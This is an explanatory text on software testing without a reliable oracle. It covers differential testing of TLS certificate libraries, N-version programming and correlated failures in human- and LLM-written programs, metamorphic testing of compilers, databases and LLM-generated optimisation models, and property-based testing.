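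Several of the causes were serious security holes:

| Fault | Libraries | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts version 1 certificates as authorities | GnuTLS, MatrixSSL | Issue certificates for any website, using an ordinary site's certificate |
| Ignores limits on site names | GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | Use a company's own authority to certify other sites |
| Ignores the permitted uses of a site's key | PolarSSL, GnuTLS, CyaSSL, MatrixSSL | Impersonate a company's website with a stolen key meant for signing software |

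The first fault arises because version 1 certificates, an old format, have no field that marks an authority. GnuTLS was supposed to accept one as an authority only if it was a root the user already trusted. The code switched off one setting to enforce this, but the function it then called checked a different one. None of the real certificates in the collection would have triggered the bug, though an attacker could easily make one that did.

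If a certificate had expired and also came from an untrusted issuer, Safari and the Linux version of Chrome warned only that it had expired. Many people click through that warning because it usually means somebody forgot to renew the certificate.

The method also missed faults. Frankencerts could not trigger another serious GnuTLS bug, which became public at about the same time, because the bug required a malformed certificate and frankencerts are always well formed.

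### Disagreements without a culprit

Brubaker and colleagues write that their method has no false positives, since any disagreement shows a real difference between the programs. But some of these differences are harmless, and a tester looking for faults would count them as false alarms. For example, one certificate extension helps the browser find the right key when an authority has several. If the extension points to an authority other than the named issuer, some libraries reject the certificate and others accept it. The standard leaves the choice to developers, so neither answer is wrong.

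Even where the standard is clear, a majority vote can give the wrong answer. An authority's certificate may state that no further authorities can come between it and the website's certificate. Brubaker and colleagues tried chains in which the website's certificate, the last in the chain, also belonged to an authority. Six of the eight libraries rejected these chains, although the standard explicitly allows them. GnuTLS accepted them because it had implemented the rule correctly, while MatrixSSL did so only because it ignored the limit.

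Developers sometimes break a clear rule on purpose. GnuTLS once checked a key's permitted uses, but its developers removed the check after people whose certificates had the wrong values complained. They also defended accepting unknown critical extensions, arguing that a company could otherwise invent an extension to shut GnuTLS out. MatrixSSL's developers leave many checks to the application that uses the library. A tester can show that these libraries depart from the standard, but whether that is a bug depends partly on what the developers have promised their users.

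Later researchers refined the method. *DRLGENCERT* (2018) counts a disagreement only if some programs accept a certificate and others reject it, so different reasons for rejection no longer matter. A library gives one verdict for a whole chain of certificates, so an error in an authority's certificate can hide whether the certificate below it is valid. *Systematic Parsing of X.509* (2018) therefore tests the chain with and without its last certificate. If the same error appears both times, it is attributed to the authority's certificate, not the last one. *SymCerts*, by Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues, uses symbolic execution to look for departures from the standard. This technique runs a program on unknown values instead of particular inputs and works out which values lead down each path.

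Other researchers have tried to turn the standards into an oracle. *ParsEval* (2024) describes a project that reduced about 7,000 lines of prose on certificate validation to about 300 lines of code. Code like this can serve as a reference program. When a library gives a different result, the tester can find the rule involved and look up the passage it came from. But if that passage is ambiguous, the programmer writing the reference code has to choose one reading, and a library whose developers chose another will appear to be wrong.

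## Do independently written programs make the same mistakes?

Agreement between two programs is evidence of correctness only if a mistake in one would probably not appear in the other. Suppose two people write the route program separately, in different languages, but both think that the shortest route is the one with the fewest roads. Both programs then have version B's fault. For the trip from P to Q, both return the direct road and 10 km, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. The programs can disagree only when several routes tie for the fewest roads and they pick ones of different lengths.

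Engineers studied this question because some safety systems depended on the answer. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs all of them on every input and uses the majority answer. Pairs of programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two programs will fail together on one input in a million. Some supporters argued that N-version programming would also make testing take less work, because testers could assume that any output the programs agreed on was correct.

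### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no outputs, including the intermediate results.

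The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. They received 15 sample inputs with the right outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, since using the same tests might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier experiment. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed.

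The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Derek Jones calculates in *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) that if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

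To check that this was not luck, Knight and Leveson calculated z = (K − μ)/σ, where K is the number of joint failures, μ is the number that independence predicts, and σ is the typical size of chance variation around μ. If the failures were independent, z would exceed 2.33 only once in a hundred experiments, but it was 100.51.

Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both Virginia and Irvine, which suggests that the faults didn't come from bad habits students picked up at one university. For example, one Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325.

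One of the shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if that point is at either end of the line and 180° if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Four programmers made another mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision it gives wrong answers in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. The same mistake therefore does not always lead to joint failures. Knight and Leveson also later found that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes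 in quite different parts of the programs.

An unclear specification can also lead programmers to make the same mistake, but Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment arose this way. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

### The criticisms

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result for years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis conjectured that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In his own group's study of six programs, identical faults had been rare. Knight and Leveson replied that this study could not test independence because it counted faults and did not report how often programs failed together. A larger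 NASA experiment, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, tested independence using 20 programs from four universities and about 921,000 inputs. It also found that the failures were not independent.

The critics also considered 200 tests far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests were only meant to check that the programs were fit for the experiment. In another study, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures. This may be because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

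Mark Joseph raised another objection, which matters more for testing. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the programs make *similar* errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no correct majority has failed anyway, because it can't do its job. That is a good answer for an aircraft, but a tester comparing two programs would notice if they gave different wrong answers. The 1,255 joint failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where programs could have agreed on an answer that the 28th program showed to be wrong.

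Knight and Leveson tested programs of at most about a thousand lines and wrote that they did not know whether their result would extend to other software. It seems not to hold for compilers. In the Csmith tests, unrelated compilers never shared a wrong answer, probably because their optimisers differ so much. In Knight and Leveson's anti-missile program, much of the difficulty was in the geometry, which was the same for every programmer.

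### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why separate work does not guarantee separate failures. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let t(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. If two programs are picked at random, the chance that both fail on x is t(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of t(x)² over all inputs, which equals:

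(mean of t)² + variance of t

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the programs fail independently. The variance measures how much t differs between inputs, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

For example, suppose half of all programs fail on each of 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The mean of t is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs, or 25 in a million. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 2,500 in a million, a hundred times higher. If one program fails, the input must be in that 1%, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

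Joint failures also limit how much voting helps. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average program fails on one input in 5,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. On inputs where most programs fail, voting raises the failure rate. If each program has a 60% chance of failing on an input (t(x) = 0.6), a majority of three fails about 65% of the time.

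All this assumes that everyone develops programs in the same way. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes a later extension in which the two programs come from different methods, such as different languages or design techniques. A covariance then replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

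This is a good reason to test the route program against the exhaustive search. The search works so differently that it is less likely than a second fast program to make the same mistakes as the route program.

Popov and Littlewood also point out that testing programs against each other can make them more reliable but less diverse. Repairs prompted by a disagreement remove faults that only one of the programs had on that input. Faults that make both programs give the same wrong output remain, so they cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

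### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing 27 programs was expensive in the 1980s, but coding agents have made it cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with Knight and Leveson's original specification. It used 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, in five agent systems. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed 200 random tests and were then run on the million inputs, with a Python reference program as the oracle.

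More than half of the programs, 27 of the 48, never failed. The others failed together far more often than independence predicts:

| Language | Programs | Joint failures | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 429 | 115 |
| Python | 18 | 419 | 24 |
| Rust | 17 | 419 | 5 |
| Pascal | 13 | 419 | 3 |

For all the programs together, z was 29.20. Jones's recalculation leads to the same conclusion, with slightly different figures for the three languages: 424 joint failures for Python against a predicted 57, 424 for Rust against 6, and 426 for Pascal against 6.

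The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 81 of the 121 pairs, the two programs were in different languages, and in 87 they came from different agent systems.

Most of this came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but sometimes a smaller circle contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault can answer that they don't.

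Ambiguity in the specification explains only a small part of the problem. The circle mistake, for example, is a geometry error. In their abstract, Ron and colleagues trace many joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. But when they analyze the code, they find ambiguity in only two conditions, both concerning angles. For these, the specification doesn't state which of two equivalent formulas to use. The formulas can give different answers in borderline cases because the program compares numbers with limited precision.

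Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. However, one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and voting works well against a single bad program. Voting did little about the shared fault. About 68% of the groups never failed on these inputs, but the rest failed on an average of about 416, roughly as many as a typical program with the circle mistake.

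This is a single small task, and each combination of model, agent system and language was tried only once. The models may also have been trained on much of the same text. The choice of agent system made some difference, since none of the admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs.

### Correlated errors in other tasks

Models also share errors when they aren't writing code. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, but the correlation was about the same, at 0.78, when questions where this seemed likely were removed.

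*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, shared an underlying architecture, or were more accurate. A tester who compares programs from the best models available may therefore have fewer mistakes to find, but the remaining ones may be harder to detect by comparison. The study didn't test programs, so it can't show how often two models would write the same bug.

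### Using disagreement to estimate error

A tester can also ask one model for many programs. A model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce a different program each time. *N-Version Assessment and Enhancement of Generative AI* (Kessel and Atkinson, 2024) proposes generating many programs this way and running them on the same tests. The most common output could then serve as the expected answer, or the tester could group the programs by behaviour and trust the largest group.

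Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what disagreement can prove. They define two probabilities for a model and a task:

- The *error*, E, is the chance that a program from the model gives the wrong output on a random input.
- The *incoherence*, I, is the chance that two programs from the model give different outputs on a random input.

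If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. If each program has probability E of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is at most 2E. The incoherence I, which is the chance that they disagree, is therefore also at most 2E, so the error E is at least I/2. For example, if pairs of programs disagree 10% of the time, the error is at least 5%. A tester can measure incoherence without knowing any right answers.

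But the bound works in only one direction. Suppose a model writes either the correct route program or version B, and the input is the trip from P to Q:

| Share of version B | Incoherence | Error is at least | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tester sees the same 18% disagreement whether the model writes version B rarely or almost always. If the model always writes version B, the tester sees no disagreement. With more samples, the tester could measure the incoherence more precisely, but that would not solve this problem.

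The bound also assumes that each input has only one correct output. Routes can tie in length, so for the route program the tester would again have to compare only the lengths.

Valentin and colleagues tested the measure with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, they had each model write ten programs and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. The programs disagreed on about two thirds of the tasks where a model made errors. When the programs all agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP (compared with 30% for all tasks) and 5% on HumanEval (compared with 11%).

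More varied programs made the method work better. For GPT-4o on MBPP, increasing the model's randomness setting from 0.2 to 1 raised the share of faulty tasks detected from 54% to 81%. Running the programs on 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised it only from 68% to 74%. This suggests that all ten programs shared many of the missed errors, so more inputs would not expose them.

Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement. This ranking closely matched the one based on correct reference programs, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. A tester could therefore use disagreement to choose a model, even though it would miss many errors on individual tasks.

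### Using agreement to choose a program

DiffCodeGen, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, uses agreement to pick one program from many. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes 18 programs for the same task.
2. A fuzzer runs one of them for a minute and saves inputs that make it execute new parts of its code.
3. DiffCodeGen runs all 18 programs on these inputs and measures how often each pair disagrees.
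4. It sorts the programs into two groups by their behaviour and returns the most central program in the larger group.

On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, choosing programs by agreement raised the share of problems solved by between 0.5 and 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini improved the most, from 40.9% to 54.4%. Choosing by agreement can help even a model that is usually wrong, as long as its wrong programs fail in different ways while the correct ones all behave alike. Rewording the request 18 times to get more varied programs usually worked no better than repeating it unchanged. With rewording, GPT-4o mini improved by only 5.5 points.

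DiffCodeGen does not guarantee that the program it returns is correct. The paper acknowledges that DiffCodeGen may confidently choose a wrong program if most of the programs share a misconception or if the task is ambiguous. With GPT-4.1 nano, the larger group held at least 90% of the programs on 293 of 511 problems, but DiffCodeGen chose a correct program on only 278 of the 511. It was therefore wrong on at least 15 of the problems where at least 90% of the programs were in the larger group.

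## How can a program be checked against itself?

Separately written programs can share a mistake, and many tasks have only one program. Without knowing any correct answers, a tester can still run that program on two inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and check that the outputs are related in that way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named this method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They took tests that a program had already passed, which testers usually set aside, and turned each one into new tests aimed at mistakes the original might have missed.

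### Source and follow-up inputs

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule saying how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Write f(x) for the correct output on input x. A relation then has two parts:

- a transformation T, which turns a *source input* x into a *follow-up input* T(x);
- a condition R, which f(x) and f(T(x)) satisfy for every valid x.

The tester runs the program p on both x and T(x) and reports a failure if the outputs p(x) and p(T(x)) do not satisfy the relation R. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) defines relations more generally, allowing them to link more than two runs and to refer to inputs as well as outputs.

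For example, sin x always equals sin(180° − x), so sin 42° and sin 138° must be equal, even if their value is unknown. A program that wrongly returns 0.68 for sin 42° passes the check based on Weyuker's bounds, but comparing the two results exposes the error if the program returns the right value for sin 138°.

If two outputs break a valid relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the relation holds, both may still be wrong. A valid relation is therefore a partial oracle. In the terms of Staats and colleagues, it is complete (correct outputs always pass) but not sound (wrong outputs can pass too). Semantic fusion uses a similar idea with two source inputs, joining two formulas with known answers to test a logic solver.

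### Three relations for the route program

Three relations for the route program are easy to state:

- *Tripling.* If every road becomes three times as long, the shortest length triples.
- *Reversing.* If every one-way road changes direction, and the start and destination swap places, the shortest length stays the same.
- *Adding a road.* A new road never makes the shortest length greater, because every old route is still available.

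For tripling and reversing, the source input is the usual map of P, Q and R. For adding a road, the source map has only the roads from P to R (3 km) and from R to Q (4 km), and the follow-up map adds the direct road (10 km). The lengths returned before and after each change are:

| Relation | Correct program | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 7 → 21 | 14 → 42 | 10 → 30 |
| Reversing | 7 → 7 | 14 → 14 | 10 → 10 |
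| Adding a road | 7 → 7 | 14 → 14 | 7 → 10 |

Version B, which looks for the route with the fewest roads, fails when the tester adds the direct road, because it switches to that road and returns 10 km although the 7 km route is still available. It would have passed if the new road had been 5 km long, because the direct road would then have been the shortest route. The relation can reveal the fault only on suitable inputs, so the tester still needs a good input generator.

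Version A passes all three relations on every map because it always returns exactly twice the correct length, and doubling both lengths does not affect whether one is three times the other, equal to it or greater than it.

### Strong and weak relations

A small change to the rule about adding a road lets it catch version A too. If the new road runs directly from the start to the destination, the new answer must be the smaller of the road's length and the old answer. With a 10 km road, the correct program passes because it still returns 7 km, and version B still fails. Version A returned 14 km before the road was added, so it should now return 10 km, but it returns 14 km again and fails. The original three rules miss version A because they compare its outputs only with each other, whereas the new rule compares its output with a length on the map.

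A relation is also weak if both runs go through the same faulty code. Many programs calculate the sine of a large angle by first converting it to a smaller one. If a program works out sin 138° by calculating sin 42°, its outputs for the two angles will match even if both are wrong.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu chose relations with this in mind. One of their examples is a shortest-path program that sometimes replaces the best distance it has found with a longer one. They tested it on a map of two-way roads by swapping the start and the destination, which should not change the shortest distance. The program then explores the map from the other end, so it will probably make a different mistake and return a different length. They also picked a town on the returned route and checked whether the shortest distances from the start to the town and from the town to the destination added up to the original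 answer. On their example map, both relations exposed the error.

Metamorphic relations can help even when the tester can check each answer directly. Another example is a program for solving simultaneous equations that fails to reset a variable between steps. Given three equations, it found the correct solution (0, 0, 1/3), which anyone can confirm by substituting it into the equations. When the tester swapped the second and third equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

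### Where relations come from

Chen, Cheung and Yiu drew relations from knowledge of the problem and experience of the mistakes programmers make. For scientific code, a relation may come from a law of physics. Testers have also inferred relations from past runs and, more recently, asked language models to suggest them. Any of these relations can be wrong and will then raise false alarms.

For instance, adding 5 km to every road can change the shortest route, even though it may seem obvious that it can't. On the map of P, Q and R, the route through R grows from 7 km to 17 km, while the direct road grows only from 10 km to 15 km. A correct program switches to the direct road, and a tester who expected the same route would wrongly report a bug. The safest way to validate a relation is to prove it. A tester can also try it on a trusted program, such as the exhaustive search on small maps. If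 the relation fails there even once, something is wrong, most likely the relation.

Some relations are valid only under certain conditions. A tester can swap the start and destination if all roads are two-way, but must also reverse the direction of any one-way roads. If the tester skips this step on the map of P, Q and R, a program would correctly find no route from Q to P.

For some tasks, strictly valid relations are hard to find. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes a study that applied 36 relations to three language models in about 560,000 tests. One relation was that rewording a question should not change the answer. The models broke the relations 18% of the time on average, but only about 62% of the 937 violations that the researchers examined by hand were real errors. In the others, the rewording had sometimes changed the meaning, or both answers were acceptable.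 Terragni points out that the method is attractive because a tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to millions of inputs. Meta, NASA and Google have all used the method.

### Deleting code that never runs

Compilers suit metamorphic testing because there are many ways to change a program without changing what it prints. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, used the simple method of deleting code that does not run. Suppose a program reads a temperature and prints a warning if it is below zero. Deleting the line that prints the warning makes no difference when the temperature is 20, because the line never runs, but it changes the output at −5. The original and shortened programs are therefore equivalent only for some inputs. Le and colleagues call two programs P and Q *equivalent modulo inputs* for a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i)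 for every i in I.

The compiler does not know that the temperature will be 20. It has to produce code that works for every temperature, and a deleted line may lead it to optimise the rest of the program quite differently. Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, exploits this in three steps:

1. It compiles a program with optimisation off, runs it, and records the output and which lines ran.
2. It makes about eight variants of the program, deleting a random selection of the statements that did not run from each.
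3. It compiles the variants at several levels of optimisation, runs them on the same input, and reports any output that differs from the recorded one.

If the original program has no undefined behaviour on that input, the variants don't either, because they execute the same statements. Orion therefore avoids the problem that made Csmith laborious to write, and has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for Csmith.

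One of the bugs Orion found in GCC involved a loop that never ran. The loop contained the calculation 2147483647 − b and some statements that changed b. Orion deleted those statements. Since b no longer changed inside the loop, GCC moved the calculation outside it, where it would run. An outer loop counted b down from 4, and at b = −1 the result would have been 2,147,483,648, one more than a typical C integer can hold. GCC treated this as undefined behaviour in the program, although the program as written never performs the calculation, and produced code that ran forever instead of stopping at once.

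Over eleven months, Le and colleagues sent 195 reports to the developers of GCC and LLVM, who confirmed 147 distinct bugs and fixed 110 of them. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 (65%) were miscompilations, compared with 34% of the GCC and LLVM bugs in the Csmith campaign. All but four of the reports came from variants of Csmith-generated programs that had not triggered a bug in their original form. One of the bugs found this way also made GCC miscompile MPlayer, a video player.

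UC Davis' *EMI Testing* describes later tools from the same group that also insert code that never runs or change code that does run. UC Davis' *EMI Project* gives a running total of 1,602 GCC and LLVM bugs, of which developers had fixed 1,007.

### Splitting a database query

Databases also optimise the queries they receive, and a mistake can make them leave out a row or return one that does not belong. Comparing two databases is difficult because each has its own version of SQL, the query language. Cockroach Labs could not use Postgres as an oracle for its own database, CockroachDB, for this reason. Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, instead check a database against itself. Their slides for the paper quote Cockroach Labs on the difficulty of comparing databases.

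Their method, *ternary logic partitioning*, depends on the fact that a condition in SQL has three possible results: true, false and NULL, which stands for a missing or unknown value. Suppose a table lists three roads. One is 3 km long, one is 10 km long, and nobody has measured the other, so its length is NULL. The tester picks a condition, such as "length > 5", and runs three queries:

- `WHERE length > 5` returns the 10 km road;
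- `WHERE NOT (length > 5)` returns the 3 km road;
- `WHERE (length > 5) IS NULL` returns the unmeasured road.

Whatever the condition, every row must appear in exactly one of the three results, so the combined results must match those of a query with no condition, which returns all three roads. For a query that asks for the largest value in a table, the tester takes the largest of the three partial results. For an average, the tester asks for sums and counts, because three partial averages are not enough to calculate the overall average.

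In July 2026, Xie reported a bug of this kind in MySQL in *Incorrect evaluation of NOT (LEAST(c,c) AND predicate) causes duplicate rows*. The table had one column, c, and one row, containing 1. The condition was `LEAST(c,c) AND c=0.5`. `LEAST(c,c)` is the smaller of c and c, which is 1, and MySQL counts that as true. But 1 does not equal 0.5, so the whole condition is false, and only the query with `NOT` should return the row. MySQL 9.6.0 returned it for both the condition and its opposite, so the three queries together gave two rows from a one-row table. MySQL's developers replied that version 9.7 already contained a fix.

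Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used databases, including MySQL, SQLite, TiDB and CockroachDB, and developers had fixed 125 of them. Of the 175 bugs, 77 made the database return a wrong result without any error. The others caused crashes or error messages, which testers can detect without a metamorphic relation.

Partitioning misses a fault if the mistakes cancel out. If a database reverses the test "length > 5", the first query returns the 3 km road and the second returns the 10 km road. Both results are wrong, but together the three queries still return every road once.

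*Constant Optimization Driven Database System Testing* (Zhang and Rigger, 2025) introduces a relation that can detect such faults. The tester has the database evaluate an expression from a query, replaces the expression with that value, and expects the query to return the same result. In one SQLite case, part of a query's condition evaluated to 0 when run by itself. The original query returned a count of 1, but it returned 0 when that part was replaced with 0.

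Zhang and Rigger added this relation to SQLancer, a database testing tool that already included ternary partitioning, and found 45 new bugs in five databases. Of these, 24 made the database return wrong results without reporting an error, and by their analysis, 11 of those 24 were bugs that none of the earlier methods could have detected. Their first version raised false alarms, partly because of rounding in fractional numbers, so they stopped using very large or very small ones. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) describes another relation, in which the tester makes the database run the same query in different ways and compares the results.

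### Relations with a proof

A new road cannot make the shortest route longer, because all the old routes are still there. Optimisation theory has many similar proofs, and Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, use them to test models written by AI. An optimisation model is a mathematical description of a decision, with quantities to choose, constraints on them, and a cost to minimise or a profit to maximise. A program called a solver finds the best plan. When a language model turns a prose description into an optimisation model, the result often runs without errors but represents the wrong problem.

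One of Li and Hai's examples is a bakery chain choosing which of three depots to operate. The depot at Brook costs $610 a week and can supply 190 crates. One of the four stores needs 110 crates. The description also gives the cost of delivering a crate from each depot to each store. The cheapest plan costs $2,760 a week, but a tester would not normally know that figure.

The prose does say what each number means, and this determines how the best plan can respond when the number changes. Li and Hai use relations such as these:

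- More capacity never makes the best plan worse, and a higher requirement never makes it better.
- If fractional amounts are allowed and a requirement rises in equal steps, each step adds at least as much to the lowest cost as the one before.
- If the problem can be solved without some activity, making that activity expensive enough has the same effect as banning it.
- If every cost comes from meeting requirements, and all the requirements fall to zero, so does the lowest cost.
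- If two activities play the same role, swapping all their numbers leaves the best value unchanged.

Li and Hai took a correct model and swapped Brook's capacity with the store's requirement. The lowest cost became $3,780, which might look plausible. But increasing the "capacity" now left the solver with no possible plan, and increasing the "requirement" made the plan cheaper. Neither can happen in a correct model, and together they show which two numbers were swapped.

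Li and Hai call these tests sound, meaning that they never reject a correct model. Staats and colleagues call such tests complete. The tests rejected none of 326 correct models. A simpler test cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its size and flags a constraint as missing if the best value changes by less than 5%. It rejected 54.9% of the same models, because a correct model may have capacity to spare.

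### What these tests cannot detect

To see which errors the tests detect, Li and Hai made 6,947 faulty models, each by adding a single error to a correct model. They tested these models in two settings. In the first, they used a human-written formulation of the problem to decide which tests applied. In practice there would be no such formulation, so in the second they used only the roles of the numbers and the model itself.

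| Error | Detected with the human formulation | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Cost or profit term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
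| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% |

The tests caught some faulty models that comparison with a known answer would have missed. Excluding the last three kinds of error in the table, 1,321 of the 5,545 faulty models still gave the correct best value for the original numbers. With the human formulation, the tests detected 40.4% of these 1,321 by changing the numbers.

Li and Hai also proved that tests of this kind cannot detect some errors. One is doubling the whole objective, which is version A's mistake. This doubles the value in every run, so any relation that depends only on the order or ratio of those values still holds. Li and Hai consider the error harmless because the solver still picks the same plan. Version A likewise returns the right route, but anyone who uses the doubled length to work out how much fuel to buy will buy twice as much as they need.

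A redundant constraint goes undetected for a different reason. If it makes no difference on any input the tester tries, the faulty model behaves exactly like the correct one, and only new inputs could reveal the fault.

If a model multiplies one number by a constant, for instance because two units are mixed up, changing that number alone will not reveal the error. Suppose a shop needs 10 crates, and two interchangeable depots charge $2 and $3 a crate. The lowest cost is $20. A faulty model multiplies the first price by ten, so it compares $20 a crate with $3 and returns $30. Raising the first price never lowers the cost it returns, as the relation requires, so the model passes that check. But if the tester swaps the two prices, the model compares $30 a crate with $2 and returns $20. The swap should not change the cost, so the different result exposes the error. This test works only when the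 problem contains two activities with matching roles.

Missing constraints are a more serious problem. When Li and Hai deleted the rule that Brook could ship crates only if the chain operated it, the lowest cost fell to $2,150, because the total no longer had to include the $610 for operating Brook. None of the tests detected the deletion, because only the human formulation showed that the rule was required.

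The proofs also assume that the tester knows what each number means. Li and Hai had a language model work this out from the prose, and it sometimes mistook, for example, the amount used per item for a total requirement. On one benchmark, the tests rejected 155 of the 562 models that gave the correct best value. Li and Hai found that 119 of these were correct models, rejected because the language model had misread the role of a number. The other 36 were faulty despite giving the right value. Li and Hai then skipped tests where a model's use of a number contradicted the role the language model had assigned to it. This reduced the rejections from 155 to 13, but it also reduced the share of models with a wrong value that the tests detected, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

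## How do property-based testing and fuzzing search for failures?

A metamorphic relation usually links several outputs of a program, but many useful rules concern only one output. For instance, the length that the route program returns must equal the total length of the roads on its route. A *property* is a statement that must hold for every valid input. In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes the property as code, and a tool generates many inputs to try to find one that violates it. Fuzzing usually needs no property, because most fuzzers detect only crashes and memory errors.

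### QuickCheck and Hypothesis

Claessen and Hughes (2000) introduced property-based testing with QuickCheck, a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The programmer supplies a function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck runs it on 100 random inputs. If any result is false, QuickCheck stops and prints the input that caused it, called the *counterexample*.

One QuickCheck example concerns reversing lists. Joining two lists and reversing the result gives the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. If the programmer mixes up the order and writes "the first list reversed, followed by the second list reversed", QuickCheck may report after a single test that the property fails for the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining and reversing them gives [1, −2, 2], but the mistaken property gives [2, 1, −2].

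In this case the error is in the property rather than the program. When Claessen and Hughes tested a larger program of their own, QuickCheck also found no errors in the program but several in their specification. They thought that correcting the specification might have taken more work than writing the program.

QuickCheck tries small inputs first and gradually moves to larger ones, so its counterexamples are often short. When they are long, the programmer needs test-case reduction, which users of these tools call *shrinking*. Andy Gill, an early user, extended QuickCheck so that the programmer could supply a function listing smaller versions of an input, which the tool then tried in turn. But a carelessly written function can produce invalid inputs and lose the original bug, for example by deleting a town from a map but not the roads that led there.

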